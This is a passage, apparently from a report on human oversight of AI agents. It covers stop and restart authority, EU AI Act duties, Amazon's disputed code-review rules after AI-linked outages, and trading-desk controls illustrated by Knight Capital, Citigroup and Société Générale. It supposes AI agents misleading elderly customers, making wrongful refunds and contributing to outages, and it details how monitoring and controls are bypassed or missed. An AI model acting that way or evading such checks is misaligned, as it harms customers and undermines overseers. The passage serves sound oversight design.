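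This matters most when the agent is making money. Suppose a sales agent doubles the number of extended warranties the retailer sells, and a controller suspects that it's misleading elderly customers. If she halts it for a day and is wrong, everyone can see the lost sales, whereas any harm from letting it run may take months to appear, and the blame will fall on several people. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can also reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly. To counter this, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the whole factory without being punished. The retailer's policy could likewise protect anyone who stops an agent in good faith, though staff probably won't believe it until they've seen a colleague make an expensive stop and keep her bonus.

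### Who can stop an agent?

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an agent without first obtaining someone else's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a person who can only recommend a halt, request a delay or publish concerns doesn't have it. They compare it to a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to be persuaded.

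At the retailer, every controller should be able to stop the refund agent. A mistaken stop makes some customers wait a few hours for their money, while a missed one cost £48,000. The balance would be different for an agent that dispatches ambulances, because stopping it is itself dangerous. The company would need a replacement ready before anyone switched it off.

It helps if people can stop part of an agent. A controller may hesitate to shut down a whole customer-service agent on a Saturday night over a few strange payments, but she'll be readier to stop it making payments and let it keep answering questions. The supervisor should also be able to stop several agents at once, in case they share a faulty model or setting.

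A stop also has to leave things in a safe state. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air while an engineer investigates, so many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough to let every aircraft land, according to Gaube and colleagues. A refund agent is easier to stop, but stopping it can still cause problems. If it has sent a payment but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded, it may pay the customer again when it restarts. If it has passed part of its work to other agents, they may keep working. Customers will also keep complaining while the agent is stopped, so someone has to answer them.

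Fewer people should be able to restart an agent than to stop it. The air traffic control template lets both controllers and supervisors disable a malfunctioning system, but its description of how they divide decisions has supervisors decide whether a system is on or off. A retailer could adopt a simple version in which any controller can stop the agent but only the supervisor can restart it. The supervisor would first need to know what went wrong and see the agent pass a test that it would have failed before the fix. If the fix changes what the agent is allowed to do, the request should go to the owner. Only the governance committee should lift a suspension it imposed.

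The retailer may want a second opinion on the restart if the supervisor's own targets depend on the agent. She will be under pressure to accept the first plausible explanation, especially when angry customers are waiting. An engineer who reports to someone else could confirm the test result in a few minutes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They ask organisations to show that someone has exercised the stop or tested it under independent observation, or else to admit that neither has happened. Their paper is mainly about AI laboratories, and it's an argument for such tests rather than evidence that they prevent harm. Still, a test is cheap for a refund agent. On an ordinary Saturday, without warning, an auditor could ask the controller on duty to stop the agent's payments, and then check:

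- how long it took from the request to the last payment
- whether payments already in the queue went out anyway
- whether any other agent carried on with the work
- where new complaints went
- whether the agent paid anyone twice after the restart

Four hundred refunds over 48 hours is about one every seven minutes, so each hour between noticing the problem and stopping the agent would have cost the retailer about £1,000.

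The number of stops in a year is a poor measure of how well this works. A high number could mean alert controllers or a bad agent, and setting a target would encourage unnecessary stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, before any stop was needed.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these duties into law, but only for certain agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but most of its substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use is in one of eight areas listed in an annex, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

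Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

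Article 26 covers the deployer, and a hiring example in Gaube and colleagues' template shows what it would mean in practice. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The system transcribes applicants less accurately if their audio is poor or English isn't their first language, which can lower their scores.

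The employer would have to use this system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the example, a tool warns the hiring manager about poor audio and transcription errors, and she can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches for differences between groups and can switch the scoring off. The employer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. It must tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on the workers, and tell applicants that it is using one to help make decisions about them.

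The employer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Unfair scoring of foreign applicants could trigger this duty. The duty doesn't cover a purely financial loss to the employer, so the law doesn't replace a company's own rules about when to stop an agent.

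None of this applies yet. In 2026 the EU passed amendments known as the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Even then, the rules probably wouldn't cover the retailer's refund agent, because deciding ordinary refunds isn't one of the listed uses. Nor would they cover most agents that write code or book meeting rooms. They would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Systems in the listed areas are exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence a decision, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A company therefore has to classify each agent by what it's used for, and check again when someone puts it to a new use. If the customer-service agent starts scoring the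 staff who work alongside it, the retailer may have a high-risk system without having bought anything new.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents at all, because companies build agents to work largely without people. It's also hard to tell whether an employer has complied. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators still lack good ways to test whether human oversight meets the legal requirements, and "necessary competence" could mean a week's training or an hour's.

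### Did Amazon make senior engineers approve AI-assisted code?

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping website and app, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* both repeated the claim and quoted an internal briefing that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes".

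Amazon denies introducing such a rule and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It adds that only one of the outages under discussion involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

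There is better support for a different rule, that engineers must get two people to review their work before changing any code. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, which relies on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes this rule as part of a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers also had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* also cites Business Insider on the extra approvals. A second Fortune (2026) article says CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

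As reported, the double review wasn't limited to AI-assisted code, and the reviewers didn't have to be senior. Amazon could therefore deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI while temporarily tightening the rules for everyone who changed critical systems. This seems the most likely explanation, although it depends on press accounts of leaked documents. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, which gives it a reason to play down the tools' role in the outages.

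NDTV's figures suggest why a general rule might be sensible. An outage on 2 March, which Amazon's AI assistant Q helped to trigger, reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. Another on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon's statement gives no figures for lost orders. If NDTV's figures are right, the much larger loss followed a change that bypassed an existing check, and a new rule about AI-written code would not have prevented it unless the software also blocked unapproved changes.

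Amazon does confirm one new approval step, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). This was one of several safeguards it added after an earlier incident at its cloud computing division, AWS. Techzine reports a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make certain changes. Amazon says the interruption was very limited and affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause the same problem with any tool.

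Requiring two reviewers per change gives engineers more work just as AI tools let them produce more code. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and Techzine reports that several engineers blamed the cuts for an increase in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. A company that wants careful reviews has to allow time for them when it sets people's targets.

Amazon revised its job guideline for software engineers later that year. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains the memo that explained the revision to staff. The revised guideline defines the job by an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team, because any description of good AI practice would soon look out of date. The memo acknowledges that Amazon has sometimes measured AI use or the number of code changes instead. It calls these measures deeply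 flawed but claims that they correlate well with the results that matter.

If a manager judges a team by its number of changes, someone who reviews an agent's code makes the team look worse each time she blocks one. Judging her by long-term results would be fairer, but according to the memo, these can be slow to appear and hard to measure. Giving her credit for preventing an outage is even harder.

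## How is a trading desk supervised?

People on a trading desk, like those on a software team, can have a reason to let a colleague's work through. A trader's profits help pay her colleagues' bonuses, so banks give much of the checking to other departments. For decades, trading firms have let software commit their money without anyone approving each order, so their rules are the most developed precedent for supervising AI agents.

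### A day on the desk

Suppose a bank has a desk of six traders who buy and sell shares in European companies, partly for clients and partly with the bank's own money. Each trader may hold up to €20 million of shares for the bank and must stop trading for the day after losing €500,000. The bank's risk department sets these limits, usually after the desk head has argued for higher ones.

Before the market opens, the desk head reviews each trader's overnight positions and any exceptions, such as a position over its limit or a trade recorded at an unusual price. He can probably tell a clever trade from a reckless one better than anyone else in the bank, but his bonus rises with the desk's profits.

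Risk staff outside the desk watch the bank's exposures through the day and add up the traders' positions. If each of the six traders holds €15 million of bank shares, all of them are within their limits, but the desk has €90 million exposed to the next interest rate decision. The desk head may have noticed this and decided the risk was worth taking.

In the evening each trader reports an estimated profit or loss. A product controller in the finance department recalculates it from the trade records, using prices from outside the desk. For a heavily traded share, both will use the closing price, and any difference is probably a recording error. The check matters more for assets that rarely trade. Suppose a trader holds bonds with a face value of €10 million and values them at 98% of that, when outside dealers would pay only 91%. She has hidden a loss of €700,000, and without the product controller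 the bank might not find it until she tried to sell.

The back office confirms each trade with the other party, then exchanges the money for the shares, usually within two working days. If traders did this themselves, one could invent a €20 million sale to make a €40 million position appear to be within her limit. A back office that asks the supposed buyer will learn that there was no sale. This check makes fraud harder but not impossible. In 2008, Société Générale found that Jérôme Kerviel had hidden huge positions behind invented trades.

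European law requires part of this separation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6, requires firms whose software makes trading decisions to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. The trader in charge of each algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must risk staff who don't report to that trader and can challenge her.

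### One order and its controls

Suppose a client asks one of the traders to buy 250,000 shares at about €20 each, an order worth €5 million. The bank's software checks the order before it reaches the exchange. RTS 6 requires a price collar, which blocks an order outside a set price range, and limits on an order's value, its volume and the number of messages the firm sends. The software must also block the order if the firm knows that the trader has no permission to trade that share.

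The order exceeds the bank's soft limit of €3 million, so a warning appears on the trader's screen. She compares the order with the client's instruction, dismisses the warning and sends the order. This is reasonable, because large orders are part of her job and the warning is only meant to make her check again. But a trader who sees thirty such warnings a day may stop reading them. In 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed a long list of warnings and sent an order many times larger than intended.

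Now suppose she types an extra zero and orders 2.5 million shares, worth €50 million. The bank also has a hard limit of €25 million, so the software rejects the order. She can correct the number, but neither she nor the desk head can override the limit.

The client may really want €50 million of shares. In exceptional circumstances, RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order temporarily and for that specific trade only. The risk management function must verify the release, and a person designated by the firm must authorise it. The rule doesn't require this person to work outside the desk, but the desk can't release the order without the risk staff. The €25 million limit still applies to the next order.

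The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a comparable rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), it covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls designed to reject erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. A broker that relied only on warnings the trader can dismiss would probably break the rule, because those warnings don't reject orders.

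A limit on each order isn't enough either. A faulty algorithm could send 25 orders of €2 million each, and none would trigger even the soft warning. Rule 15c3-5 therefore requires brokers to check orders individually and over short periods, look for duplicates, and apply their credit thresholds to the total. RTS 6 adds a throttle, which switches a trading system off after it has applied the same strategy a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The retailer's £6,000 weekend cap on refunds would work similarly.

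Under both rules, when a hedge fund trades through a broker's connection, the broker must also control the financial limits, since the fund would naturally like generous ones. The American rule requires "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets the broker hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The broker providing the connection remains responsible even then.

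RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a kill switch in case an algorithm sends orders that nobody intended. The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, sent each order. Without that information, it could only cancel everything at once. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

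A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. If the algorithm has already bought €30 million of shares, the bank still owns them, and someone has to sell them without driving the price down. RTS 6 therefore requires a plan for managing leftover positions and a policy on when to use the switch, and firms must test these arrangements every year. Speed also matters, since Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

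### American rules on supervisors

Most American brokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to assign each registered person, including traders, to a supervisor who is responsible for that person's activities. The firm must keep a record of its supervisors' names, and the dates they held the role, for at least three years. If somebody discovers a bad trade after eighteen months, the firm can look up who was supervising the trader on the day of the trade, even if both have left.

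Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, report to people they supervise, or depend on those people for their pay or continued employment. A firm too small for this can make another arrangement, but it must write down why it needs one and how the arrangement still provides proper supervision. FINRA also requires procedures against subtler conflicts, including those that arise because a trader brings in a lot of revenue. These are harder to prevent with a rule, because a supervisor may still worry that a valuable trader will leave.

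The rule presumes that one manager won't be the on-site supervisor for more than one main office. A firm that wants an exception has to consider whether the manager has the "capacity and time" to supervise each office, the volume of business, and the distance between the offices.

A principal, a manager whom the firm has registered with FINRA in that role, must review the firm's transactions and leave written evidence of the review. The principal needn't examine every trade in detail if the firm has a reasonable system for finding the risky ones. For reviews of emails and other messages, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date and what it did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A supervisor can delegate the reading but remains responsible for it.

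FINRA's *Supervision* describes this rule as one of three that work together. Rule 3120 requires a firm to test whether its supervisory procedures work, correct them where they don't, and report the results to senior management at least once a year. Under Rule 3130, the chief executive must certify each year that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing its compliance policies, and must first meet the chief compliance officer to discuss those processes.

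Rule 15c3-5 requires the chief executive to sign a second annual certificate, stating that the firm's order controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, this certificate is based on periodic testing of the controls. A chief executive is unlikely to test a price collar herself, so her signature is about as reliable as the tests behind it, though signing gives her a personal reason to ask whether anyone ran them.

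### European rules on algorithms

RTS 6 focuses more on the software than on the trader. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that executes orders, a person designated by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many instruments it can trade and how many exchanges it can use. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these obligations.

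The firm must record each material change, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. The retailer would have known who set its £500 refund limit if it had kept such a record.

Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, its approval arrangements and its plans for emergencies. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies identified in the report.

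Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the European Union. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, adds expectations in *Testing and deployment*. The people who test an algorithm should not have worked on its code. A variation, such as a version for another region, should be tested and approved as a new algorithm.

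Firms follow these rules unevenly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, reviewed firms' controls on algorithmic trading in 2025. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that some firms had outside auditors examine their annual self-assessments, which often led to recommendations that the firms then tracked. Weaker firms had out-of-date policies and unclear documentation, which suggests that a yearly self-assessment doesn't by itself keep policies current. Compliance staff also varied in their technical knowledge, which affected their ability to challenge the traders.

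### Britain's rules on named people

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis damaged confidence in regulation. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles before they start. Firms must certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit and proper for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to almost everyone else.

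Under FCA rules, the certified staff include anyone who approves the deployment, amendment or combination of trading algorithms. They also include anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. The rule covers algorithms the firm bought as well as those it built, and moving an existing algorithm to a new exchange counts as a new deployment. Traders who use the firm's own money also need certification if they could significantly harm the firm or its customers, as do their managers.

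Several people often sign off on an algorithm, and the FCA specifies which of them count as approving it. If an engineer approves the code and a risk manager approves the limits, both count. If several people of different rank approve the same thing, usually only the most senior counts. But if the firm's procedures don't require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail, both do. In that case, a department head who signs a list of algorithms without reading it shares the approval with the analyst who checked them.

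A senior manager above the certified staff has a Duty of Responsibility. If the firm breaks a rule in the area she manages, the regulator can penalise her personally, but only if it shows that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Lawyers call this the "reasonable steps" test.

Suppose an algorithm manipulates a share price for a week before anyone stops it. The senior manager probably never saw any of its orders, but she can still be held to account for trades she couldn't have checked, because the test is how she ran the area. She has a good defence if she appointed a competent person to run algorithmic trading, read the reports and followed up a rise in alerts, but a poor one if she ignored two audit findings that the alerts didn't work.

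### What Britain is changing

Britain has begun to loosen the regime. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) announced a first set of changes, including to criminal record checks, references and certification, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October the FCA and PRA proposed abolishing certification. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms would no longer have to identify certified roles, reassess the people in them every year, or obtain regulatory references for them from previous employers. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the regulators plan to make final rules in the second half of that year, but Parliament must first pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill.

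Ending certification would affect about 139,000 people who perform 261,000 certified functions, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). It would save an estimated £133 million a year.

The government had already consulted on taking certification out of statute. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its summary of the 58 responses, reports that a significant majority agreed. Large firms said they carried out thousands of annual assessments that added little value, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority argued that certification encourages individual accountability below the senior managers, and that without it standards could vary between firms, particularly smaller ones. The majority isn't surprising, since the respondents included banks and other regulated firms, which bear the cost of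 certification. Their complaint may still be right, because a certificate that a firm renews automatically is little evidence about the person who holds it.

Someone would still have to approve each trading algorithm, because RTS 6 also requires it, but that person would no longer need a yearly certificate to do so. FCA rules would still require firms to check people's honesty and competence when they take the job and whenever there is reason to. The PRA would require banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that only people of good repute and integrity do work that used to need certification.

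A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) says certain firms could appoint the chair of the board's risk committee or the head of internal audit by notifying the FCA, without waiting for approval. These people would still have the Duty of Responsibility. The FCA would also abolish two other senior roles, and firms would have to reassign those roles' responsibilities to the remaining senior managers. Some respondents to the government's consultation had warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps or overburden the people who remain.

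### How a limit breach reaches the board

These rules require only parts of a procedure for handling a limit breach. For example, a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires American dealers in privately negotiated derivatives to have written guidelines on how management should respond when the firm exceeds an internal risk guideline, and on how the governing body will periodically review the whole system. The people who monitor risk must also be independent of the traders who create it.

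Take the trader with the €20 million limit. At noon she holds €19 million of shares, and by two o'clock the price has risen so far that they are worth €21 million. She has breached her limit without buying anything. If she had bought another €2 million of shares instead, the breach would be more serious, and it would raise a second question, because the software should have blocked the order. The first record therefore needs to show what caused the breach as well as its size. At a well-run bank, it might travel like this:

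| Who | What they do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Trader and risk analyst, within minutes | Both receive an alert; the analyst asks for an explanation | Time, position, limit, cause and the trader's answer |
| Desk head, the same afternoon | Tells her to sell €1 million of shares, or asks the risk department for a temporary increase | His instruction or request, with his reasons |
| Risk manager, the same afternoon | Grants the increase until a fixed time, or refuses it | The decision, who made it and when the increase expires |
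| Risk committee, monthly | Looks for repeated or long breaches; changes limits or restricts a desk | Breaches by desk and trader, how long each lasted, and any action with a name and a deadline |
| Board or its own risk committee, quarterly | Questions management about serious breaches and about patterns | The cases it saw, its questions and what management promised |

RTS 6 requires the first alert within five seconds of the event. It also requires firms to test their contact procedures for emergencies outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach one another in time. The bank chooses the later deadlines.

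The desk head or the risk manager should resolve most breaches. Reviewing every one would leave the board little time for other work, so the bank needs rules for which ones to escalate. It might send a breach to the head of risk the same day if the position is more than 10% over its limit or is still over it at the close. A trader's third breach in a month might go to the risk committee even if all three were small.

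The committee should also see how often the risk manager has renewed temporary increases. Each renewal may look sensible to the risk manager, but if the trader gets an extra €5 million until Friday, and then again every Friday for two months, she effectively has a €25 million limit that the committee never approved.

Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading* says that the better firms in the FCA's review handled alerts efficiently and had formal policies for escalating them. It recommends that senior managers and boards get more than a log of deployed algorithms, including information on how the algorithms perform.

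Suspected market manipulation is reported through a different channel, because the desk head may be involved or may want to keep the profits. Under RTS 6, monitoring staff tell the compliance function about trading that may break the rules, and compliance can report it to the exchange or the regulator. In the United States, a firm with an investment banking business must tell FINRA each quarter about its internal investigations into possible insider trading or manipulation. If an investigation finds a violation, the firm must send FINRA a report, signed by a senior officer, within five business days of completing the investigation. The report must include any disciplinary action the firm took.

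## What do trading failures show, and how far does the comparison hold?

Knight Capital, Citigroup and Société Générale all had trading limits and staff who were supposed to watch for trouble. Each lost money after a warning had appeared on someone's screen. The cause was old software at Knight, a typing error at Citigroup and a dishonest trader at Société Générale. An AI agent could fail in ways that resemble all three.

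### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

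The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors that morning, and Knight's engineers had written new code for it. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and did not retest the function afterwards. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

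Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had read and understood the first one would have had nearly an hour and a half to find the faulty server.

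When the market opened, 212 small customer orders set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Senior staff did notice an unusually large position building up at the opening, in an account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, so whoever was watching had to remember the limit. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

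Nobody had instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and in one attempt removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Knight's assignment of duties left gaps. The technician had to install the code, the senior staff watched positions, and the technology team fixed faults, but nobody was assigned to read the emails. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate on the order controls, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule. This wording was a drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed, and a supporting report from eight senior employees contained a similar one.

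Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for different reasons.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC's other requirements may have mattered more. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, enforced limits and responded to incidents. It couldn't dismiss the consultant without approval from the SEC's staff. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes, and later check that they were working.

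### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order form had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

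The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the units by the price of the index. The price feed was down and the software had filled in a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of these were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling down. One of them should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A second box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

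| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

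The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and a block like that would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

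Monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was away on scheduled leave and handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out. The desk providing cover, which usually watched orders from outside clients, didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices fell, its staff called other desks in the bank and read the newswires to find out why.

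At 09:07 the trader noticed that the bank's position looked wrong, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 09:10. A separate team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, so other investors may also have sold at poor prices. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also required a review by an outside expert.

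The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, staff overlooked an alert about a rejected order, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another.

Within two weeks of the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit would have stopped this order, but it would still allow a basket almost 70 times larger than the trader intended. A mistaken basket below the limit would be stopped only if it triggered another control.

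### Société Générale and the 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel's job at Société Générale was to sell a type of warrant, which lets clients bet on the price of a share or an index. He was supposed to offset the bank's risk by trading the underlying assets, so that the bank would gain or lose little when the market moved. From 2005 he instead bet on the market's direction, in small amounts at first and in very large ones from March 2007. He recorded fictitious trades in the opposite direction so that the bets appeared to cancel out.

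Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, identifies 947 fictitious trades of this kind. By 18 January 2008 he had bet €49 billion that European share indices would rise. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over three days, losing €6.4 billion. Net of the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007, the loss was €4.9 billion.

Kerviel's manager was the first person responsible for checking on him. That manager left in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio. The new manager had no experience of running a trading desk. He did compare the desk's net position with its €125 million limit, but the fictitious trades made the net position look small. He didn't regularly consult the database of trades or the tool that explained profits and losses. The inspectors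 believe that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

Departments outside the desk had separate duties to check Kerviel's trades, his accounts and the firms he claimed to have traded with. The inspectors reviewed these departments' emails and counted 74 alerts, meaning exchanges in which control staff had found something wrong with his trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

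The alerts stopped with the people who raised them. When someone questioned a trade, Kerviel would lie about it, cancel it or change it, and seven times he forged an email. Once the anomaly disappeared, the person who had questioned it had completed their procedure. The inspectors found few cases of control staff breaking the rules, but staff didn't tell a manager about even very large anomalies unless a procedure required it. Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades, so he didn't have to explain himself to the same people too often.

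The bank also received warnings from outside. In November 2007, Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded, sent it two letters of inquiry. One question was about purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The department handling the letters passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager, who didn't react.

His reported profits should have been another warning. He declared €43 million in 2007, six times as much as the year before and 59% of the desk's earnings. About €25 million of this supposedly came from trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors could attribute only about €3 million to legitimate trades of that kind. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), his bonus for 2006 was €60,000. He asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

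The fraud was discovered because staff who calculated the bank's capital requirements noticed eight enormous trades with a single counterparty. Kerviel gave them a confusing explanation, then claimed that the trades were really with a different firm. On 18 January managers met and one suggested phoning that firm. The call revealed that the trades didn't exist.

How much his superiors knew is still disputed. The inspectors concluded that they did not know about the fictitious trades or the size of his positions. Kerviel insisted that they did, and Mediapart describes a later report that casts doubt on the bank's account because of the many alerts in 2007. The bank had an obvious interest in finding that its managers were careless rather than complicit. Either way, his superiors had enough information to ask harder questions.

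Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that France's Banking Commission had inspected Société Générale in 2006 and 2007 and recommended tighter security. The bank's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) describes its changes after the fraud, made partly in response to recommendations from the finance minister. The bank limited the size of positions before offsetting trades are deducted, and added checks on cancelled and modified trades. It also created a department responsible for the security of all trading, because the earlier controls had been split between units that didn't pool their reports. Nearly 200 people worked on the changes, which the bank expected to cost more than €100 million over two years.

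### What carries over to AI agents

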